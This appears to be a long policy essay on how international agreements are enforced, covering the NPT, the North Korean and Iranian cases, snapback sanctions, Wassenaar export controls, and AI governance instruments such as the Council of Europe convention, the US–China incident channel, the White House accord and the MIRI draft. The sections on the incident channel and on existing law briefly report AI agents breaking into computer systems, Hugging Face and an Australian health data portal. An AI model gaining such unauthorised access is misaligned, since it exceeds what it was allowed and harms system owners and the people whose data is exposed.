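The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. If its inspectors find a problem, the director general reports it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. When the Board finds a state in non-compliance, the agency's statute requires the Board to tell the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Council then decides on penalties, and each government applies them through its own laws, customs officers and banks.

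| Step | Who decides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and report | IAEA inspectors and director general | The inspected state, by denying access |
| Finding of non-compliance | IAEA Board, by simple majority | No single member |
| Sanctions | Security Council, by nine of fifteen votes | Any permanent member |
| Applying the sanctions | Each government | Legally nobody, in practice each government |

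A majority of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance and still delay reporting it to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report it until February 2006. The Council may also take no action on a report, as happened after the Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007.

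### Leaving with three months' notice

Article X allows a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (quoted in Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). The state must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but no one else has to accept the explanation.

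The NPT's three-month notice period is shorter than the six or twelve months required by most of the withdrawal clauses in Helfer's sample, but far longer than a well-prepared state needs to produce the material for a bomb. American military intelligence estimated in May 2025 that Iran could probably produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a week. The notice period is therefore useful mainly if the departing government is still willing to bargain, or if other states have already agreed how to respond.

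North Korea was willing to bargain when it first moved to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had joined in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect.

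In 1994, after the United States had considered bombing its reactor site, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, because it had used up all but one day of the notice period in 1993.

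Article X doesn't mention suspending a notice of withdrawal. Critics argued that the old notice had lapsed and that North Korea had to give three months' notice again. That period would have ended in April 2003, so this objection matters little today. Some governments also deny that a state can use withdrawal to escape the consequences of earlier breaches. The parties have never ruled on North Korea's status, and for years the chairs of their meetings avoided the question by keeping its nameplate themselves.

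The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, but China opposed sanctions and the Council took no action on the report. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

In 2009 the Council promised to address any future withdrawal notice without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspections department, proposed that the Council also decide in advance that a state which withdraws after a finding of non-compliance must keep its nuclear material under inspection. An ally of the violator could then no longer veto that requirement. The Council has not adopted the idea, probably because permanent members prefer to judge each case when they know which state it concerns.

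### Sanctions that governments must apply

Five days after the 2006 test, the Council unanimously ordered sanctions on North Korea. It tightened them after each of the country's five later tests. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home. Russia and China voted for all of these measures.

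These sanctions are mandatory, but the UN has no customs service to enforce them. Each government decides how many ships to search and traders to prosecute, and the Security Council has not punished any government for weak enforcement. The legal duty probably matters, since a government that ignores it has to hide or deny what it is doing, but it may not be enough to stop a government that has a strong reason to keep trading.

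China's choices matter most because it accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's trade in most years. China enforced the 2017 sanctions strictly at first, and South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86 percent in 2018. Enforcement later weakened, and UN experts reported that North Korea was shipping coal into Chinese waters again. Suppose the full penalty of 200 in the earlier numerical example were divided among countries according to their share of the violator's trade. If China accounted for 90 percent of that trade and was the only country not to take part, the violator would lose only 20.

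Russia had a stronger motive to break the sanctions once it began using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine. The expert panel that reported on violations needed renewal every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, ending 14 years of UN monitoring, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports. Russia could not end the sanctions the same way, because they have no end date and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them.

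In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own team to monitor sanctions on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, found that Russia had sent North Korea more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, over twice the UN limit. Nobody can veto the team's reports, but they carry less weight with governments that distrust Washington, because the other ten members are all American allies or close partners. The team also has no UN mandate to demand information.

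The sanctions made North Korea poorer and probably slowed its weapons work, but they came after it had a bomb. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads by January 2025.

### How snapback turned the veto around

The Council imposed sanctions on Iran at an earlier stage, when Iran had no nuclear weapon. Between 2006 and 2010 it passed six resolutions that demanded a halt to enrichment, restricted arms and nuclear technology, and froze assets, according to The Media Line's *US, 40 Nations Move To Enforce UN Sanctions on Iran*. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

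Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so negotiators created a procedure that became known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of a significant breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted, and if the draft failed, the old sanctions returned automatically (UN News, 2025). Russia and China therefore couldn't use a veto to block the sanctions, because vetoing the draft would restore them.

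Like the WTO's reversed consensus, snapback imposes the penalty unless members agree to stop it, but stopping it takes nine votes and no veto rather than unanimity. In the earlier numerical example, a permanent member friendly to the violator cut the expected loss to 65, well below the gain of 100. Suppose instead that Britain, France and the United States would each independently veto continued relief with probability 0.95. Even if every other member voted for relief, it would continue only about once in 8,000 times. The expected loss would be almost 160, provided that everyone then applied the sanctions.

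Russia and China accepted this partly because it would expire on 18 October 2025. Iran accepted it in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. This weakened deterrence, because a penalty deters a state only to the extent that the state can avoid it by complying. If Iran expected to lose 120 of the 200 even while complying, it would lose at most 80 more by cheating, which is less than it would gain.

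The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal, and almost no government treated the sanctions as restored. Snapback removed the need for a vote to restore sanctions, but governments still had to agree that the mechanism had been validly triggered.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of sanctions

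From 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits in stages. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while the deal allowed 3.67 percent and a bomb normally needs about 90 percent (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 12 June the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites (News, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). The Board did not report the non-compliance to the Security Council at that point.

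Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's foreign minister has suggested that the finding gave the attackers political cover (Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*). It did help them justify the strikes, but it probably did not cause them, since Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations the previous November. In July Iran formally stopped cooperating with the IAEA.

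Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before it would have expired. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. In September, Iran and the IAEA reached a preliminary understanding in Cairo on inspections, but this did not satisfy the Europeans.

On 19 September, four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Neither draft came close to the nine votes needed to pass, so no permanent member had to use its veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the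 trigger, whereas the Council had taken ten months to impose its first sanctions on Iran after the Board's report of February 2006.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia's representative argued that the three European states and the United States had lost the right to invoke snapback by violating the deal themselves (United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2025), complainants must first exhaust the deal's dispute procedure. Russia also holds that the matter left the Council's agenda when Resolution 2231 expired, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

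The argument about prior violations is much stronger against the United States than against the Europeans. The Europeans never left the deal, although Iran complains that they failed to deliver the trade the deal had promised. The claim about expiry is weak if the trigger was valid, because the sanctions had returned three weeks before the resolution ended.

The dispute has left the sanctions with almost no UN supervision. Resolution 2231 brought back the old sanctions committee, but the committee needs a chair, and Council members choose chairs by consensus. By September 2026 it had not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could still obstruct monitoring. They rejected eight candidates for the committee's expert panel and then vetoed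 the panel's renewal, The National reports.

Willing states have again tried to enforce sanctions themselves. The United States and 40 partners met in Prague in January 2026 to coordinate enforcement, and some countries accepted American technical help. After the September veto, Washington began planning a monitoring body outside the Council, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). France had said it would study how to ensure enforcement, and Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions the team on North Korea as a possible model.

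In the numerical example, snapback raises the probability of a decision to almost one but doesn't change the share of members who act. If members carrying 40 percent of the penalty refuse to apply it, snapback deters no better than the example's recommended sanction, which fell just short of deterring. The restored resolutions also don't ban purchases of Iranian oil, most of which China buys, so even full compliance would have left Iran its main source of foreign income. American sanctions had done more economic damage for years.

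### Access and threats to withdraw in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war in which they bombed nuclear sites that inspectors had not seen since the previous June. On 9 September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls Council action unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the report, have vetoes. The Board took almost fifteen months to send the report, but sending it earlier would probably have changed little.

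Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant that month but not Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Iran might have enough 60 percent uranium for ten weapons if it enriched the material further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). IAEA rules call for monthly checks on such material, but inspectors have made none for well over a year. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about before the 2025 war.

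Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war ends permanently and the United States meets its conditions (Khaleej Times, *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites*, 2026). On 19 November, China and Russia joined Iran in demanding credible guarantees against further attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The same day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

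Iran's concern about the risk is reasonable, because a report on what survived would help an attacker choose targets. But the treaty's inspection duties have no exception for war. American diplomats also note that inspectors have kept working in Ukraine, although the comparison is imperfect because Ukraine wants them there.

Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave the treaty. In spring 2026, members of parliament introduced a withdrawal bill, arguing that the treaty had not protected Iran's nuclear sites from attack. After the September referral, lawmakers submitted another bill, which needed the speaker's approval before parliament could debate it, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving, according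 to The Insider's *AP* report. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among Iran's leaders and in Iranian society.

By late November Iran had not given notice of withdrawal. Leaving the treaty would end its legal duty to accept inspections, but Iran already keeps inspectors out of the sites that matter most. Withdrawal would also give the United States and Israel another argument for attacking, and might embarrass Russia and China, which have defended Iran partly by appealing to its rights under the treaty. Threatening to leave may therefore be more useful to Iran than leaving, unless its leaders decide to build a weapon openly.

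The strikes did more immediate damage to Iran's enrichment programme than the sanctions had. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants since June 2025. But inspectors have lost track of the uranium, which Iran could enrich at a small hidden site if it still has working centrifuges. The strikes improved deterrence by denial but made detection much harder, and every later response depends on detection.

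### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal. South Africa dismantled six weapons before it joined in 1991.

Downs and colleagues' objection applies here, since most members never wanted a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested it in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by trying to separate the treaty's effect from the preferences of the governments that joined. They found that members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But such preferences are hard to measure, partly because the governments that most wanted a bomb had strong reason to hide it.

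American alliances probably explain much of why states that could have built nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, did not. American protection reduced their need for a bomb, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection. In the 1970s it used this kind of pressure to stop secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan did some of that work while bound by the treaty, so membership alone did not prevent it, but IAEA inspections helped expose it.

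Threatening sanctions may also have worked better than imposing them, as Drezner found for economic coercion in general. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s the prospect of American sanctions has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. North Korea and Iran had little to lose from American sanctions, so their cases may make sanctions look less effective than they are.

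Military strikes have had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack made Iraqi leaders more determined than they had been before. Iraq remained a treaty member throughout, and inspectors missed most of the programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

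The treaty still helps even if alliances and threats prevent most proliferation. Inspections give governments some confidence that their neighbours are not building nuclear weapons, so fewer of them feel they need their own. Inspections also produce evidence that allies can use to justify pressure. No other country followed North Korea out of the treaty, partly because South Korea and Japan kept American protection. An Iranian bomb could do more to push other countries to build their own. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed one, his country would follow as soon as possible.

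## Existing agreements on frontier technology

Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections, and the UN Security Council can order sanctions against a violator. No agreement on newer technologies such as quantum computers, advanced chips or AI provides for either. Governments have agreed on lists of sensitive goods whose export they control, signed a treaty on AI and human rights that is not yet in force, and announced a US–Chinese channel for warnings about AI accidents. Six American companies have made safety promises at the White House. No government has adopted any of the draft treaties that would limit AI training.

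| Instrument | Legal force in late 2026 | Who judges a breach | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls | Political commitment | Each government | None between members |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Not in force | Each party, with recommendations from the others | None |
| US–China incident channel | Political commitment | Each government | None |
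| White House accord | Voluntary promise by companies | Each company and its outside auditor | None |

### Common lists, separate licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Japan, India and most of Europe. They agree by consensus on which goods to control, and each applies the lists through its own laws, as the WTO explains. These decisions bind members politically but not legally, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The arrangement has no penalty for a government that licenses a sale its partners consider reckless, although a company that exports a listed machine without a licence may face prosecution at home.

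Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto each other's exports. COCOM, the Cold War body it replaced, had a rule against approving a sale that another member had refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Wassenaar has no such rule. When a member approves a sale of the more sensitive dual-use goods that another member refused in the past three years, it has up to 60 days to tell the others, so the goods may have left before they find out.

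If each of the 42 members agreed independently with probability 0.95, as in the earlier numerical example, they would approve a new item only 12 percent of the time. For years they approved new items much more often, because technical experts settled most details in advance and few governments had a reason to object. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries cut off its access to advanced technology. This gave Russia a strong reason to object to new items, since any addition would have made it easier for other members to restrict the same goods.

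Members then failed to agree on any significant additions to the lists in 2023 or 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech*. The stalled proposals included controls on quantum computers and on machines that print metal parts. Russia was probably the main obstacle, though SIPRI notes that negotiations over the lists were often slow even without a Russian veto. Members could not easily remove Russia either. It would not vote for its own expulsion and valued membership partly because it could block proposals that might harm it, according to a report described by WorldECR (2024).

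CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024 that would exclude Russia or work around it. Several governments instead adopted matching controls under their own laws. On 6 September 2024 the United States restricted exports of quantum computers, equipment for making semiconductors, metal 3D printers and the technology for an advanced type of transistor. The Netherlands expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment on 7 September, Japan expanded its control list on 8 September, and Norway followed on 3 October. The American rule waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave allies a commercial reason to match the American ones.

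These governments did in four weeks what Wassenaar had failed to do in two annual rounds. The EU took longer, updating its common list in September 2025 to include goods whose listing Russia had blocked, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). In the meantime, some EU members relied on national lists. SIPRI still credits Wassenaar as the forum where members discussed many of the controls they later adopted separately.

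A few allies can adopt export controls faster on their own than through Wassenaar, but those controls cover fewer countries and differ from one country to another, as Mondaq's *The UK continues to expand its controls on emerging technologies* observes. A buyer can then look for the supplier with the loosest definition. Some countries outside Wassenaar, such as Israel, base their controls on its lists, and they have no common text to copy when a few allies act separately. China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor this smaller group of allies.

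How many countries must cooperate on export controls depends on who makes the goods. Dutch and Japanese companies make nearly all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, so three or four governments can deny a buyer those machines without help from the other Wassenaar members. Quantum technology is harder to control this way because laboratories in many countries, including China, can build it. Some proposals would also use export controls to penalise states that stay outside an AI agreement, and those penalties would depend on the same suppliers.

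### A treaty that lets parties choose how to treat companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Its principles, which include transparency, accountability, privacy and equality, apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them.

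For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time. The choice works like a partial opt-out, because a government that picks other measures must still act but largely decides for itself what is appropriate.

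Three parties or signatories had filed declarations by late October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will apply the principles through its existing AI Act. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*, so part of what it promised other governments will be delayed.

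The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided that they comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover an experiment in which an AI agent broke into patients' records. It probably would not cover training a powerful model in a closed laboratory, even if the model later proved dangerous. The convention reflects its origin in a human rights organisation, and Stoyanova considers this context necessary for understanding its scope in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

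Once the treaty takes effect, its parties will meet as a conference. Each must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors, and DataGuidance's *CoE Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the treaty prescribes no specific penalties. The treaty's closest equivalent to a sanction is that the conference may restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe over serious human rights violations. Breaking the rules on AI is not enough to trigger this restriction. People harmed by an AI system may still have remedies in national courts, which the treaty requires governments to provide where their existing human rights obligations call for them.

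No government yet has even a duty to report under the Council of Europe's AI convention, because the treaty has not taken effect. The treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but only the EU had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that are, such as Norway or Ukraine. LexBlog explains that the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. Even if all four had ratified on 15 December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

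Signing has a small legal effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify it. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting human rights in AI, while ratification would require domestic approval and expose it to a conference that might develop firmer expectations.

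### What the flexibility bought

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) attributes the treaty's weak text to a choice between ambitious rules and broad membership. Germany, France and several other EU countries thought broad membership mattered more, and they gave up little because the EU's AI Act would bind them anyway. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, pressed for flexibility in how the rules applied to private companies because Congress had not settled its own approach. Campaign groups warned that the treaty might become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

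The concession won signatures from outside Europe, but the AI convention has not yet taken effect. Two years is not an unusually long wait for a Council of Europe treaty. The organisation's cybercrime convention opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004, also after five ratifications. To match that pace, the AI convention would need four more ratifications very quickly. The signatures only partly support Helfer's view that flexible terms help to attract members, because a government can sign a treaty without accepting most of its obligations.

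Any one party could also keep out a non-European country that did not take part in the negotiations, because such countries need unanimous approval to join. China has not signed. A treaty that covered the Chinese government and Chinese companies would do more to reassure the US government than another European signature, but it would do little about dangerous models if it kept the exemptions for defence and research.

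### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When they met again in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as largely theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

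After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, except that the White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used the usual term. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits by or in November. Neither set a date for opening the incident channel, and the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted that they had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

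In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese governments had begun "that important work" and also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The two governments were still developing a direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

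Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff to judge which events meet it. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

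A government that fails to give a warning would break a political promise but face no agreed penalty. It may still want to warn the other country to protect itself. If an AI agent running in one country shut down a hospital in the other, the second country might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate, and a prompt explanation would reduce that risk. A government has much less reason to report a dangerous failure that never left the laboratory, because the report would reveal what the model can do and how poorly its developer controlled it. The channel should therefore work better for preventing accidental conflict than for exposing reckless development.

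A US-China AI hotline may go unused when relations are worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Lee (2026) defends the hotline on similar grounds in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, arguing that comprehensive rules could take years and that an emergency mechanism may be the minimum that rival governments can accept in the meantime.

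### The White House accord

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump announced on 29 September 2026. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No foreign government or company took part, so the accord is not an agreement between states and contains no promise that China could hold the United States to.

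The one-page text calls for four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. A committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

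The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the accord unfavourably with the binding agreements that its writer negotiated with companies for the US committee on foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and nobody could prove that they had broken such a statement.

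The promise is slightly stronger than that criticism implies. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories also declare that their companies "are committed to doing this". A company that announced an outside audit and never arranged one would clearly break its word. If it had advertised the audit to customers or investors, it might also face claims under ordinary American laws against deception. But Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert cited by Nautilus, noted that the accord does not define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls", so a company could satisfy much of the text with weak controls. The accord also contains nothing about slowing development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged two weeks earlier.

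### Whether soft commitments change conduct

Supporters see voluntary promises as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a significant positive step and a starting point for industry-wide standards. If six companies hire auditors, the auditors learn how to inspect AI systems, and a later law can draw on their methods. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Hoxtell also considers non-binding international principles a useful foundation for later regulation, although they lack enforcement.

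Wassenaar is probably the best evidence for this argument. Its lists are only political commitments, yet members write them into national laws that exporters must obey. Regular meetings also produced technical definitions that governments could adopt separately when Russia blocked a collective decision. But the commitments were effective because prosecutors could enforce the national laws. The accord's signatories are companies, which cannot pass such laws.

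El Espectador also raises the possibility that the many overlapping AI principles are becoming customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. A practice becomes custom only if governments follow it consistently and believe the law requires them to. If a government insists that its promise is voluntary, that is evidence against such a belief, even if the government keeps the promise.

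Critics respond that a promise without consequences leaves the incentive to race unchanged. The former negotiator's main objection is that the accord does not reduce what a company gains by continuing to test more powerful models. Auditors make detection more likely, but the accord sets no penalty, so customers, insurers or courts would have to impose one. They can do so only if they learn the results, and under the text quoted above, auditors report their findings to the company's own board.

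Companies' record on an earlier set of promises falls between these positions. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden that were more detailed than the new accord. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public conduct. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The average was only 17 percent for protecting models from theft, which is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, and some would have taken the same steps without promising anything. But the pattern resembles that of shallow treaties, with better compliance where less is required.

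### What international law already requires

States also have duties that do not depend on any of these instruments. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Such efforts could start with existing law rather than a new treaty. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, helped form the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers who have explained how existing law applies to cyber operations. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, more than 100 specialists signed each of the group's statements, and the group plans to address AI too. In a statement on health care, the signatories argued that a state must take all feasible steps against a harmful cyber operation from its territory once it knows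 or should know about the operation.

General rules can cover technologies invented after states accepted them. A separate article in Just Security notes that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban on the use of force and the laws of war to all weapons. States' duty to control harm from their own territory is similarly broad. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors. The Court held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. By the same reasoning, a government that knows an AI system on its territory is attacking another country may already have a legal duty to warn that country, even if the US–Chinese channel never opens.

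A government's duties before anything goes wrong are harder to define. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. International law does not normally treat a private company's act as the act of its government. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have to show that it had failed to take reasonable precautions against a risk it knew or should have known about. As more such incidents become public, governments can less plausibly claim that they could not have foreseen the next one. But lawyers could still disagree about whether reasonable precautions meant an audit, a licence or a halt to training.

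Existing law therefore gives a victim grounds for a complaint, but it has the same enforcement problem as most of the treaties. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has not given its own. An injured state may suspend some of its obligations towards the offender in response, though few governments would risk a quarrel with either country over a data breach. Even a judgment may not bring prompt payment. The Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, and the two governments did not settle the claim until 1992.

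## The MIRI draft: an AI agreement run by US–Chinese consensus

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has drafted an international agreement to limit how powerful AI systems may become. Governments have not yet agreed to any such limit. MIRI published the text in November 2025 and a conference version in July 2026. The draft would halt work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) until researchers know how to build it safely, which its drafters think could take decades. It provides for inspectors, limits on computing power and, as a last resort, attacks on data centres. But nearly every collective decision would need the consent of both the United States and China, the two countries best able to break the rules.

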